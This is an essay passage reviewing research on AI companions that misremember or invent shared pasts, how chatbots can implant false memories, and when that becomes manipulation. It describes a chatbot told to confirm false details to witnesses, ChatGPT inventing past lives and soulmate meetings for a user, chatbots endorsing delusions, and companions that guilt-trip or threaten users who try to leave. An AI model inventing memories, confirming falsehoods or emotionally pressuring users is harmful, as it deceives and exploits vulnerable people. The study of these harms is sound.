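- Another had been in a small car crash and wanted help with a letter. ChatGPT kept defending the other driver, which is a case of mixing up people.
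- A third had started a Character.AI story in a particular park, and the character later said it had never been there. That is a false statement about the past, though it denies an event instead of inventing one.

Guo, He and Quan (2026), in *Before Bringing It Up*, interviewed 14 users of Xingye, Doubao, Character.AI and similar products, eight of them specifically about memory. They distinguish inventions from mix-ups but give only examples, not counts. One person who role-plays at length had to correct a romantic backstory the AI had invented for a character, objecting, "That episode does not exist." Another found their own academic details in material about somebody else. This second user estimated that they had trouble with the AI's memory every three or four days, counting every kind of failure.

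Neither set of interviews includes a case quite like Mara's phone call, in which a companion describes a private moment with the user that never happened. The made-up backstory comes closest, but it belonged to a fictional character.

Larger studies use categories too broad to isolate reports of false shared memories. *Technically Love* (2026) sorted Reddit posts about romance with AI and put 31% of them under technical issues, which included login trouble, updates and bot behaviour. A post about an invented anniversary could be counted in the same category as one about a failed payment.

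Inventions are probably underreported as well. Danisan asked people how often their chatbot forgot things, which is unlikely to bring up a pleasant story that turned out to be false. People can also report an invention only if they recognise it. To do that, they have to remember that the event never happened or look it up, and Replika shows them only four months of chat.

### The largest count of complaints

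In *Companion AI and Ethical Design*, Vidler and Middleweek (2026) studied complaints on a much larger scale. They collected about 158,000 posts and comments written in Replika's main Reddit community between March 2017 and 1 January 2021. They used a list of 321 words and phrases to select 14,081 of these and sort them into five categories, which can overlap. They also used software to score the mood of each post from −1 to 1.

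| Category | Records | Share | Average mood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional errors, such as failed logins | 3,126 | 22.2% | +0.035 |
| Language processing, such as scripted-sounding replies | 2,868 | 20.4% | +0.074 |
| Contextual understanding, including forgotten disclosures | 1,800 | 12.8% | +0.069 |
| Lost progress, such as a reset history | 866 | 6.1% | +0.067 |
| Intimacy language, such as "I love" | 7,032 | 49.9% | +0.198 |

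Memory complaints fall mainly into two categories, contextual understanding and lost progress. Users described companions that kept asking about dead relatives, forgot a partner's name, or reopened painful subjects users had confided. This kind of forgetting may hurt a grieving user more than many invented memories would. Asking how someone's late mother is doing also falsely implies that she is alive.

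None of the five categories covers invented memories. The posts also predate the large language models that now write companions' replies. Users at the time often complained that Replika sounded scripted, and such a system was probably less able to invent a detailed memory of an evening with the user.

Of the 14,081 records, roughly 8,000 mention an error, and 976 of those also contain intimacy language. The other 6,000 or so must contain intimacy language alone, so not all the records are complaints. About 22% of the records that mention an error concern contextual understanding, but this figure is rough because the sorting relied on matching words. "Forgot" appears 417 times, for example, and some of those uses could be about something else, such as forgetting to log in. Vidler and Middleweek say the word list still needs checking against posts labelled by hand.

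Vidler and Middleweek argue that losing a shared history hurts users more than other errors do, and they compare the reaction to bereavement. The mood scores give little support for this, since posts about lost progress score about the same as posts about clumsy language. Posts that combine affection with an error score slightly higher than posts about errors alone, and Vidler and Middleweek interpret this as love and pain together. But the scoring software treats "love" as a positive word, so those posts would score higher anyway. The text of the posts would be better evidence, but Vidler and Middleweek quote none of it, to protect the users' anonymity.

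In December 2020, an update wiped the history that companions had built up with their users. The number of posts tripled in the following weeks, and many users wrote as if they were grieving. The update also left some people unable to reach their companion at all, so lost memories explain only part of the reaction.

### Being remembered and sharing more

Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed 15 users of companion apps, including Replika, Character.AI, Kindroid and Nomi, in February and March 2025. The study was about privacy, but memory came up repeatedly. Many users began by sharing basic facts and shared more as the companion came to seem more human. Several said that its ability to recall past conversations made the relationship feel meaningful. This feeling of being "seen" or "heard" led four of them to share more than they had intended.

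One user was more careful with ChatGPT, which they called "the very intelligent box that I put information into", than with their companion, which seemed to have an identity. People told their companions about problems with mental health, family and money, among other things. Most held back identifying details such as photographs or full names, but several worried more about the company losing their conversations than about it collecting too much.

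The interviews can't show how much memory contributed to this openness. People who grow fond of a companion tell it more, which gives it more to remember, so closeness and recall would rise together even if memory had no effect on openness. Still, the users' explanation is plausible, and it matches what people say about human friends.

Chiu and Foote did not check whether the companions' memories were accurate. In their discussion, they assume that a companion retains information more precisely than a person does, which is hard to reconcile with the errors found in tests of memory systems. If feeling remembered encourages people to talk, a convincing false recollection should encourage them just as much. Suppose the companion falsely recalls that Mara phoned from Lisbon one night because she couldn't sleep. She may not remember any call, but she does sleep badly, and the apparent concern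 prompts her to explain why, which gives the company personal information that it keeps.

Users may share less after they notice an error. Three of Danisan's twelve interviewees said they became less open or gave fewer details after memory failures. Two others were as open as before or more so.

### How a false recollection can hurt

Six of Danisan's interviewees reacted more strongly when the chatbot got something personal wrong. They described hurt and disappointment, whereas mistakes on neutral subjects had only annoyed them. One said it felt as though the chatbot wasn't listening. Another compared it to a sister forgetting their birthday, and was especially put off by wrong descriptions of themselves, the one subject on which they were sure of the facts. A false recollection may feel worse than a gap because a companion that fondly recalls a trip Mara never took seems to have someone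 else in mind, while one that asks whether she has travelled this year only lacks the information.

An error like this can also make a user doubt that the companion ever knew them. In *I tell him everything that I do*, Henriksen, Asadi and colleagues analysed 111 posts from the Replika community and their 4,401 comments, collected in May 2024. After updates, some companions forgot names or misstated personal details, and their users struggled to see them as the same partner. The community calls this "Post Update Blues". One user was shaken when their companion declared its love and then immediately began discussing divorce, saying their marriage wasn't working. The companion may have invented these problems, but it isn't clear from the post whether the two had ever had any.

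Mara could have similar doubts. If the phone call never happened, she might wonder whether the companion's sympathy over her quarrel at work had any basis either. The quarrel is in the record, but she would have to check to know that. No study has followed users through a discovery of this kind. The closest evidence comes from Danisan's interviews, where the introvert called the contradictory advice a "reality check" and became sceptical of the chatbot.

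Some users describe these experiences as gaslighting, which means making people doubt their own memory or judgement. The examples from Replika's community don't quite fit, because they don't describe an argument with a companion over whether something had happened. One user complained of being "gaslit" by an update, and another accused the people behind the app of gaslighting.

When a chatbot had the facts wrong, one Character.AI user in Danisan's interviews would "just gaslight the bot" until it accepted the right version, and would abandon the bot if that failed. Repeating a correction may end the argument, but a chatbot that gives in to repetition would probably give in to a mistaken user too. So if Mara insists that she never phoned and the companion apologises, the apology isn't evidence of whether she did.

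Correcting a companion also takes work. One of Danisan's interviewees had spent at least 30 hours talking with a single character, which had become a "huge crutch". Whenever it made a mistake, they tried to correct it as quickly as possible. Another started new chats and explained everything again. A third copied out old conversations and condensed them into bullet points for the chatbot to read. These corrections may not last, since memory systems often miss them.

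Users may also be reluctant to correct a companion for emotional reasons. *Digital Companionship* (2025), a study of people who use companions and general assistants, found that some felt obliged to protect their AI partner's "memories", even though they did not think of these as real. To such a user, deleting the memory of the phone call could seem like harming the companion. Mara would also have to reject what sounds like a kind thought.

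### What donated conversations show

*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines chats donated by Replika and Character.AI users, so it doesn't rely on what users remember or choose to post. After removing chats that were only role-play, the researchers had 114 conversations from 110 adults. Three to five people labelled the user's messages in each conversation using the Taxonomy of Relational Risks, which lists 14 behaviours linked to emotional overreliance and 35 kinds of harm. The researchers kept a label only if a majority agreed on it.

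At least one of the overreliance behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, but most instances were normal uses of a companion app. The two most frequent behaviours, treating the companion as a friend or partner and telling it about one's private life, together made up 62% of all instances. Nguyen and colleagues say that neither is harmful in itself.

Twelve conversations (10.5%) involved observable harm, most often negative emotions and dependency. In one, a man told his Replika that his wife was cheating on him, and it asked his name. He replied that he was heartbroken and felt it wasn't listening.

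Two of the 35 harms concern the user's own memory. Undermined self-trust means that a conversation leads the user to distrust their own memories, or to distrust them more. It occurred once in each of two conversations, 1.8% of the total. Undermined recollection, in which the user shows signs of forgetfulness after talking with the companion, never occurred. The published case descriptions don't link either instance of distrust to a false recollection.

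These low numbers are weak evidence about long relationships, because most of the conversations were probably short. Among the donors whose chats had usable timestamps, half had histories spanning about two and a half hours or less. In that time, a companion accumulates little shared history to misremember. The average was 92 days, so a few people had long histories, but the paper doesn't report harms separately for them.

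The scheme would also miss many false recollections in a longer sample. It labels the user's behaviour and any harm to the user, but not the companion's claims about the past. If Mara thanked the companion for the story about the phone call, a reader might mark her as treating the companion as a friend, but no label would record that the call was invented. People who begin to doubt their own memory may also not mention it to the companion. Experiments can test for such changes more directly.

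### Users who are untroubled or enjoy it

Many users don't report harm from their companions. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) analysed 1,506 posts from a Reddit community for people with AI partners, and 71.0% mentioned no harm. Emotional dependency or addiction came up in 9.5%, and confusion about reality in 4.6%. People who post there are likely to be happier with their companions than those who gave up on them, and someone who posts about something else may still have been harmed. But the figures suggest that distress isn't the usual subject of conversation there.

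One of Danisan's interviewees felt disappointed for perhaps a millisecond when ChatGPT forgot something. This user saw it as just a robot, so they didn't mind repeating things and were more open with it. Another found memory failures shocking at first but came to expect them. A third wouldn't care much if ChatGPT forgot a conversation about paint colours, but would care if it forgot a nutrition plan or a situation at work.

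For people who write stories with a companion, invention is much of the appeal. One user in Nguyen and colleagues' sample asked a companion to talk about its "life as a spy". A reply full of made-up missions would be what that person wanted, and it would not mislead anyone who took it as fiction. Yet role-players can be strict about what has already happened in a story, as the objection to the invented romance shows. They may welcome a new event but resent being told that it happened earlier in the story.

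People also disagree about which real memories a companion should keep. In *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025), a study of people who built their own supportive chatbots, one participant valued having negative memories included because real relationships aren't entirely positive. Another wanted to block certain memories and bring them back later. Both cared about how the shared past felt as well as how complete it was, though neither asked for false memories.

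Being remembered is also pleasant. One of Guo and colleagues' interviewees felt more immersed when a character recalled something unprompted, because the character then seemed like a real person. Another said it felt as though the character had really lived through their stories together. A user in *Digital Companionship* described a "warm, fuzzy feeling" when everyday things called past conversations to mind. An invented memory could give the same pleasure while the user believed it, and perhaps afterwards if they never much cared whether it was true.

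Another of Guo and colleagues' interviewees, who writes long romances with an AI, expects a companion that refers back to an earlier episode to give specific details that match it, not just claim to remember. This is a sensible test, but it depends on the user remembering the episode accurately.

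## How a companion's false account can change the user's own memory

Checking a companion's story against one's own memory is less reliable than it seems, because the story can change the memory. If the companion keeps mentioning a phone call Mara never made, she may begin to picture it. Psychologists have studied this process between people for decades, and since 2024 a few experiments have replaced one of the people with a chatbot.

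### How people come to remember things that never happened

When people recall an event, they rebuild it from fragments and fill the gaps with expectations and things they learned later. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett described memory this way in 1932. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) review some of the experiments that followed in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*. In one, people watched a video of a car accident and estimated the speed. Their estimates varied with the verb in the question, such as "hit" or "bumped". In another, researchers led a quarter of participants to remember getting lost in a shopping mall as children, though this had never happened. A recent replication with more people produced the false memory in 35% of them.

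A combined analysis of eight such studies, with 423 participants, found that 30.4% formed a false memory and another 23% accepted the event to some degree. The false memory rate rose to 46.1% when the suggestion contained details about the person, involved imagining the event and came without a photo. A companion's false recollection can easily meet all three conditions. The story about the phone call, for example, mentions Mara's sister, prompts Mara to picture the night and comes without a photo.

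*Psychologists implant false beliefs to understand how human memory fails* (Dolan, 2026) describes a recent study in which highly plausible events were much more likely to produce false beliefs, but only when people thought the event had happened just once. Mara is therefore unlikely to believe that she went to Lisbon, since she would have to forget spending June at home. She could more easily accept that she and the companion once talked until dawn, since it would be one late conversation among hundreds.

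People also lose track of where a detail came from, a failure of what psychologists call source memory. Memories aren't stored with a record of their source, so people infer it from clues such as how vivid the memory is, whether it includes a place and time, and whether they remember the effort of thinking it up. When those clues are weak, they go by how familiar the memory feels or how easily it comes to mind. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025) points out that language models produce very fluent text, which people may later mistake for their own.

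In one experiment, 184 people thought of solutions to problems and wrote a sentence about each, sometimes alone and sometimes with a chatbot. A week later, they were asked where each idea and sentence had come from. They did worst when either the idea or the sentence, but not both, had come from the chatbot. Compared with work done entirely alone, the odds of naming an idea's source correctly were 95% lower when the chatbot had supplied the idea and the person had written the sentence, and 86% lower when the person had supplied the idea and the chatbot had written the sentence. The drops in accuracy are smaller than these drops in odds. If people were right 90% of the time about their own work, they would be right about 31% of the time in the first case and 56% in the second. The participants also overestimated their own accuracy.

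Reminiscing with a companion is similarly mixed work, since the user might supply the occasion and the companion the details. Mara's question about Vienna already contained a source error, because she had told a friend about the trip but remembered telling the companion. The companion confirmed her mistake by answering "Of course!" and added a detail about a night train.

### Why a companion's version may carry weight

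Long-married couples often remember together, adding details and correcting each other, which can make a memory richer and more accurate. But the philosopher Lucy Osler notes in *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) that partners who share a false memory can also make each other more confident in it. People look to others to confirm what was real, and an AI companion can seem to give that confirmation even to someone who knows it is software. *Knowing oneself with and through AI* (2025) makes a similar point about the stories people tell about their lives, which take shape in conversation and depend partly on how the listener responds.

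A companion also appears to keep records. Most people know their own memory is patchy, and they expect a computer to save what they type. If Mara and her companion disagree about something she said last winter, she might reasonably assume the companion is right. But its memory entries may be loose paraphrases, and Feng and colleagues cite research showing that users often only partly understand what a companion retains.

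No study seems to have measured whether users trust a companion's memory over their own. But a machine can affect people's memories even without a reputation for perfect records. In an experiment that Chan and colleagues cite, a social robot gave people wrong information before a memory test. 77% of the false words turned up in their answers, and the robot's influence was comparable to a person's.

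### An experiment with witnesses

Chan and colleagues ran the best-known test of a chatbot's effect on memory. They showed 200 people a silent two-and-a-half-minute video of an armed robbery and divided them into four equal groups. Three groups then answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained a false detail. One question was about a security camera at the place where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot.

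The first group answered on a form. The second answered a scripted chatbot, which asked the same questions and made no comment. The third talked to a chatbot running on GPT-4, which responded to each answer. The control group skipped this step. After a short break, everyone took a memory test, and nearly all took it again a week later. The researchers counted a false memory whenever someone leaned towards "yes" on one of the five false details. The table shows false memories as a percentage of the maximum possible.

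| Group | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 10.8 | 20.4 |
| Form | 21.6 | 29.2 |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8 | 28.4 |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 36.4 | 36.8 |

The GPT-4 chatbot produced more than three times as many false memories as the control condition on the first day, and they had not faded a week later. But the control group's rate had nearly doubled by then, perhaps because the first test had included the false details. This narrowed the gap between the groups from 25.6 percentage points to 16.4.

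This chatbot was much more misleading than an ordinary one. Its instructions were to confirm the false details and to treat correct answers as inconsistent with the evidence. When people agreed about the car, it praised them and said the camera had probably filmed it. When one participant doubted that any robber had a tattoo, the chatbot replied that this "does not coincide with the records we have", and the participant later reported seeing a tattoo.

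That exchange illustrates how supposed records can override a person's doubts. A companion would probably back down sooner and apologise if Mara said she had never phoned. The danger is greater if she says nothing, or answers warmly because she likes the story.

Elizabeth Loftus, who pioneered this research and worked on the study, told The Atlantic that slipping a falsehood into a seemingly unrelated question is one of the most powerful ways to alter a memory. She also said that giving people feedback on their answers affects them. A companion can do both without intending to mislead. If it asks Mara whether she has slept better since the night she phoned, it treats the call as fact, and it can then respond with sympathy to whatever she answers.

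Chan and colleagues also report that the GPT-4 chatbot roughly doubled people's confidence in their false memories compared with the control group. But any false memory scored at least 1 on their scale, and the control group averaged 0.475, so people without false memories must have counted as zeros. The score therefore reflects both how many people had a false memory and how sure they were. Some participants may also have answered "yes" because a supposed police chatbot had told them so, not because they remembered it.

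People who were less used to chatbots formed more false memories, which might mean that regular companion users are harder to mislead. But people who knew more about AI in general also formed more of them, so it would be unwise to rely on experience for protection.

### Misinformation slipped into a discussion

Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025), in *Slip Through the Chat*, tested a less obvious kind of suggestion. They split 180 people into five groups of 36, and each person read an article about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in the UK. A control group did nothing further. Two groups then read an AI-written summary of the article, and two discussed it with GPT-4o. In each pair, the AI was honest with one group and mixed false points with true ones for the other. Everyone then said whether each of 15 points, ten real and five false, had appeared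 in the article.

In *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026), the group that talked with the misleading chatbot had the most false memories and recalled the fewest true points. The misleading summary had a smaller effect, which Hedrih says could be due to chance. Conversation therefore seems to matter, not just exposure to false statements. Unlike the witness experiment, this study included an honest chatbot, which makes it a better comparison. However, participants were tested immediately afterwards, so the study doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

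The results on confidence were nearly the opposite of those in the witness experiment. People who had talked with the misleading chatbot were the least confident in their memories, including their accurate ones. One possible reason is that the police chatbot praised people for agreeing with it, while the false points in the discussion conflicted with an article participants had just read. A companion could leave Mara sure of a call she never made, or less sure of things she remembers correctly. Nguyen and colleagues count this kind of self-doubt as a harm.

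*Tell Me What I Missed* (Zhou, Gong and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, used a chatbot with no instructions to mislead. Twenty-eight people watched a 36-second surveillance video of an apparent robbery, then wrote a witness statement with GPT-4. Thirteen used the ordinary version, and fifteen used one that followed guidance for interviewing witnesses, so it could ask what colour a vehicle was but not whether the vehicle was red. An hour later, both groups scored about 24 out of 50 on a memory test.

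The study had no group that wrote without GPT-4, so the equal scores don't rule out an effect on memory. Participants who used the ordinary version did rate the intruder less favorably, averaging 8.2 against 10.0 on a scale from 3 to 21. With so few people and four such comparisons, that difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.043). If it is real, a chatbot might change someone's opinion of an event without changing the facts they remember. A companion that keeps calling Mara's quarrel at work a betrayal could have that effect even if its record of the quarrel is accurate.

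### The grandmother's scarf

The participants in these experiments had no personal connection to what they were remembering. *Remember You* (Li and Lan, 2026) studied people who did, through interviews with 26 people in China who had used chatbots to simulate someone who had died. Nearly all had done so for at least two months. Most had simulated a parent, grandparent or other relative, and others had simulated a boyfriend, a friend, a teacher or a celebrity. Many used Doubao, a general-purpose chatbot, and supplied it with the dead person's stories, habits and turns of phrase.

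One participant, aged 29, showed her simulated grandmother an old photo. Speaking as the grandmother, the chatbot replied that the day had been windy and that she had told the participant to wear her scarf, but the participant had wrapped it round her grandmother's neck instead. The participant had no such memory, and wondered, "Does this memory actually exist and I just forgot", or had the chatbot invented it? The reply was plausible, affectionate and about a single occasion, and her grandmother, the only other person who could have settled the question, had died.

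Li and Lan also describe changes that involve no invented event. One woman said talking with her simulated grandmother had strengthened memories that had been vague. This may be because the chatbot kept returning to the stories she had given it. Another said she would gradually forget her father's stern side because she didn't want him to be like that. People also left things out of what they told the chatbot from the start. The woman with the scarf story avoided private family matters and preferred to share warm memories.

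A companion's memory store could have a similar effect on how a user remembers their own past. If extraction keeps the holidays and leaves out the boredom, and the companion brings up only the holidays, the user will rehearse those memories more often. The user's overall picture of the past could then become too rosy, even if every recollection is accurate.

Some of Li and Lan's participants explained errors away. One man attributed his simulated uncle's lapses to old age. For others, a mistake broke the illusion and made them distance themselves. Obvious errors may therefore change memory less than plausible ones like the scarf, which users have no clear reason to doubt.

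The study can't show how often simulations change memories. Li and Lan did not record what people remembered beforehand, and they had no comparison group of mourners who used photographs or talked to relatives instead. Their questions were also suggestive. For example, they asked whether sustained interaction had "subtly influenced your actual memories of the deceased", so anyone who reported a change may have been responding partly to the wording.

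### Ward's argument about mnemonic distortion

The Oxford philosopher Helena Ward analyses cases of this kind in "Conversational AIs and Mnemonic Distortion" (November 2026), which SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026) describes at length. Ward defines mnemonic distortion as a harm in which a simulation's misrepresentations enter someone's memory of a dead person. Part of how they think of that person then comes from the software.

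Ward accepts that memory is always a reconstruction and that a sibling's version of events can change it too. Simulations pose a particular risk because of what Ward calls "boundary conflation". A reply might repeat something the simulated person wrote, extrapolate from their views or have no basis, but it appears in the same chat window and the same familiar voice. Ward compares this to reading a biography of an author one already knows well. The familiar parts are right, so the reader believes the new parts as well, and nothing on the page marks the invented ones. People who only want comfort are also at risk, since a simulated father who comments on today's news still leaves them with a belief about what their real father would have thought.

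The scarf story supports part of this argument. The granddaughter could not tell from the reply whether it described a real day, but she noticed the problem, and nothing in the interview suggests that she came to remember the scarf. The woman who let her father's sternness fade is an even weaker example because she changed the picture of him herself. Li and Lan's published cases are therefore better evidence of how distortion could begin than of completed distortion.

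Ward also argues that the risk depends on how developers design a simulation. The witness experiment supports this, since the same misleading questions produced more false memories when the chatbot commented on people's answers. Changing who the chatbot claims to be may do less to reduce the risk. Manning, Sullivan and colleagues (2026) had 16 people try simulations that spoke as the dead person and others that spoke about them in the third person, and the participants often ignored the difference. Hulick (2026), in *AI ‘ghosts’ can comfort mourners*, describes a small study suggesting that emotional fit, more than accuracy, may make a simulation feel real. If so, people might accept a false account that moves them more readily than a true one that feels awkward.

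Unedited photographs make no new claims about the person, which is why Ward considers photographs safer, but edited ones do. In an experiment described by the MIT Media Lab, people looked at images and later saw AI-generated videos made from edited versions of those images. They had about twice as many false recollections as a control group. A companion that sends a generated picture of "our evening in Lisbon" could influence the user's memory more than one that only describes the evening.

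Ward writes about the dead, but boundary conflation applies equally to companions. Mara's companion mentions the real quarrel at work and the invented phone call in the same tone. Mara also has more reason to believe her companion than the granddaughter had to believe the simulated grandmother, because the companion took part in their past conversations, while the simulation was absent on the windy day.

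### Osler's argument about hallucinating with AI

Osler makes the broader claim that people can "hallucinate with AI". This claim builds on distributed cognition, the theory that thinking and remembering can extend beyond the brain to tools and other people. A standard example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who finds a museum by looking up its address in his notebook, which on this theory is part of his memory.

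Osler imagines an Otto who relies on a chatbot instead of a notebook. When he asks it for his favourite places in New York, the list includes a "Yankee Museum for Contemporary Art" that does not exist. If the chatbot also generated a picture of him there, he might come to remember a visit. Osler considers this an error in Otto's remembering as a whole, not just in the chatbot's reply.

In a second kind of case, the user supplies the false belief and the chatbot supports it. Osler's main example is Jaswant Singh Chail, who entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021 after his Replika had encouraged his plan to kill the Queen. Osler argues that a companion can be especially persuasive because it stores a person's ideas and seems to agree with them. The saved chat may look like proof that somebody else shares the belief. Mara's exchange about Vienna is a harmless example, because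 she could reread "Of course!" and take it as evidence that she had told the companion about the trip.

Chail's case provides little evidence about memory. Doctors judged that he had psychosis, and his delusions concerned his identity and his mission. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) covers more people and analyzes real conversations that involved delusions. Chatbots endorsed a delusion in 28.6% of their messages and users in 15.3% of theirs. A statistical model in which users and chatbots influenced each other fitted the conversations significantly better than one in which only the users influenced the chatbots. This supports Osler's account of mutual reinforcement, though with some 390,000 messages even a weak influence could be statistically significant. The study measured beliefs, not memories of events.

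The witness experiment is more relevant to memory. With the same misleading questions, false memories rose from 26.8% with the silent scripted chatbot to 36.4% with the one that gave feedback. Osler's account would predict this, because approval should strengthen the effect of false information. But the participants took the memory tests without the chatbot's help, so the simpler explanation that they had picked up false details and kept them is enough. Osler acknowledges that the practical concerns remain even for readers who reject distributed cognition.

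### No test yet on a user's own history

None of these studies tested whether a companion's false recollection changes what a user remembers about their own life or past chats. The experiments used videos, articles and brainstorming tasks, and the interviews were about people who had died. The effect could be weaker with a companion, because Mara knows her own life far better than anyone knows a robbery they watched once. It could be stronger, because she is fond of the companion and may hear the same story many times. Chan and colleagues cite earlier research in which repeated suggestions made false memories more likely. Their own follow-up lasted only a week, while a companion can keep bringing up a false memory entry for months.

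Knowing that a companion is artificial may not protect users' memories from its false accounts. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had classified as probably written by teenagers. They found that this knowledge did not prevent guilt, grief or a sense of obligation, but they did not test whether it protects memory.

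Unlike the granddaughter, companion users can often check what happened. Mara can search the chat log to see whether she ever mentioned Vienna or talked with the companion until dawn. For events outside the chat, such as a trip to Lisbon, she would need her calendar, her photos or her sister. She also has to find the original exchange, not the companion's later story about it, which Replika's four-month limit may prevent. If she already remembers the call, she has little reason to check.

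## When invented intimacy becomes manipulation

In the spring of 2025, ChatGPT told Micky Small, a screenwriter in southern California, that she had lived many lives, that it had been with her through them, and that she was about to meet her soulmate, a woman. Small kept asking whether what it told her about her past was real, and by her account it never retracted its claims. She went to meet the woman twice, but nobody came.

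### Micky Small's two appointments

Small started using ChatGPT, a general assistant, to outline screenplays while she took a master's degree. During an ordinary writing session, it told her that it had been with her "through lifetimes" as her scribe (Bond, 2026, *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her*). According to CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*, it also said that the two of them had been "building worlds" for much longer than a year and a half. No chat log could support either claim about their shared past.

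Small thought this was crazy, but ChatGPT went on to say that she was 42,000 years old (CBS News gives 12,000) and had known her soulmate in 87 earlier lives. It also said the two women had owned a feminist bookshop in 1949. In the FT Tech Tonic podcast episode *Artificial intimacy*, Small recalls that the story included a fig tree in their front yard. The chatbot named itself Solara, and soon she was talking to it for more than ten hours a day. She told Bond that the more the chatbot insisted, the more she thought the story might be true, and that after a while it felt real.

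ChatGPT then set a meeting for just before sunset on April 27, at a bench in a nature preserve by the sea. Small checked the spot beforehand and found no bench, so ChatGPT moved the meeting to a beach a mile away. She waited there until after dark. When she asked what had happened, ChatGPT dropped the Solara voice and apologised if it had led her to expect something in real life. It then resumed the Solara voice and told her that her soulmate wasn't ready.

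The second appointment was at a Los Angeles bookshop on May 24, at exactly 3:14 p.m. Again nobody came. When Small confronted ChatGPT, it agreed that it had led her to both appointments and called itself "the voice that betrayed you". This apparent confession isn't evidence of a plan, because Small had just accused ChatGPT of breaking her heart, and a model that had agreed with her for two months was likely to agree with that too.

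Small shared transcripts with NPR, but the claim that nothing she wrote invited the story rests mainly on her word. She believes in past lives, but says firmly that she neither asked for role-play nor told ChatGPT about any past lives of her own. The story may have started innocently. A screenwriter's chats are full of invented people and places, and a system that loses track of what was fiction could later present them as fact. Small links the change to an April 2025 update to ChatGPT's memory, according to CBS News. The timing roughly fits, but it is weak evidence that the update was the cause.

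The claims about the meetings were false predictions rather than false recollections. But the invented past made them believable, because Small could expect a woman she had supposedly loved in 87 lives to turn up. Small used GPT-4o, an unusually flattering model that OpenAI retired in February 2026, so her case is weak evidence of how today's assistants behave.

### What the word "manipulation" requires

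Small told FT Tech Tonic that the experience felt exactly like being gaslit by a person who had falsely said they loved her. But in everyday speech, manipulating people means steering them on purpose, usually in a way they would object to if they noticed. A con artist knows that the soulmate doesn't exist, while a model that confabulates has no true account to hide and may have no aim concerning the user. If manipulation requires intent, then ChatGPT misled Small badly but did not manipulate her.

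A good argument for this view is that, without some reference to intent, every software fault that happens to please a customer would count as manipulation, and the word would lose its force as an accusation.

Researchers who study app design tend to define manipulation without reference to intent. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort et al., 2026) uses an established definition of a "dark pattern" as any interface that alters people's choices or the information they get in a way that benefits the designer at the user's expense, whatever the designer intended. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) proposes a narrower term, "relationship-based deceptive patterns", for designs that exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships to get them to act in the product's interest instead of their own.

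One practical reason to judge by effects is that an outsider can see what an app does but not what its developers discussed. A more fundamental reason is that a company can end up with manipulative software without anyone planning it. If developers keep whichever version of a model holds users longest, they may select for inventing memories and making users feel guilty while believing that they are only improving the product.

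But in Small's case, the story benefited neither her nor OpenAI. The company had nothing obvious to gain from her waiting on a cold beach, and ten hours of chat a day costs money to run. If she paid a flat monthly fee, her long conversations might even have lost the company money. Yet hers is the case that most people would be tempted to call manipulation.

A workable definition needs something from both views. A false recollection is manipulative if it moves the user to do something that serves the company at the user's expense, and if it would no longer do so once the user knew it was invented. Whether anyone is to blame is a separate question, which depends on what the company intended, or knew about and allowed to continue. ChatGPT deceived and harmed Small, but under this definition it is doubtful that it manipulated her.

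### An error, a plea and an advertisement

Suppose a memory entry loses the word "might", so Mara's companion says that she went to Lisbon. Nobody intended this and nobody gains from it, so it is an error on either view.

The phone call is less clear, because the story could prompt Mara to confide more in the companion, which benefits the company. She may also feel better for having talked, in which case the company's gain didn't harm her. It would be hard to keep calling this innocent if the company learned that such stories make people open up and decided to leave them in.

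It also matters whether the user is fooled. One of the 16 young adults in Chen and Hiniker's study felt lonely while travelling and sent her companion a photo of the place. The companion recommended a nearby Hunan restaurant. When she found the restaurant, the companion said it had once eaten there with colleagues on a business trip. She knew the companion had made this up to suit its character, but she still felt less lonely. An invention that works just as well when the user knows it is false is closer to fiction than to manipulation.

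Suppose Mara writes that she is going to delete the app, and the companion replies, "But you promised you'd never leave me, the night you phoned from Lisbon." If she stays because of a promise she never made, she has been manipulated by the definition above. It is harder to show that anyone intended this. Chen and Hiniker interviewed a woman whose Character.AI companion threatened to kill itself if she left. Another user had written the character, based on a mentally ill figure from a book, and the company supplied the model and the platform. Possibly none of them meant to frighten her. If manipulation requires intent, this would have to be called an accident, which seems wrong when the platform could have prevented it.

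The last case is a company that advertises a memory it knows to be unreliable. This is manipulation on both views, because the company itself makes the claim to people it wants as paying customers, and the model's state of mind is irrelevant. It is hard to show what the company knew. But benchmarks such as HaluMem have shown how readily memory systems store an assistant's inventions, so any company selling memory at the end of 2026 has at least had reason to check its own.

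### What companions say when users try to leave

The best evidence on manipulation by companions concerns goodbyes. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first examined whether people say goodbye to chatbots. On three platforms, 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations contained a farewell, and in the longest conversations the share could exceed half. The software can therefore detect from a goodbye that a user is about to leave.

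They then tested six popular apps, collecting 200 replies to farewells from each. GPT-4o wrote the user's side of each chat, exchanging four pairs of messages with the companion before sending something like "I think I'll log off now". Two people classified the replies. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used emotional manipulation, ranging from 13.5% in Chai to 59% in PolyBuzz, with Replika at 31%. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, produced no manipulative replies.

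To measure the effect, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4 and then say goodbye. The companion answered either neutrally or with one of five manipulative lines taken from the apps. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read one such exchange and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using the app.

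| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Further messages sent | Further seconds spent | Intention to quit, 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hook ("I want to say one more thing") | 15.5% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
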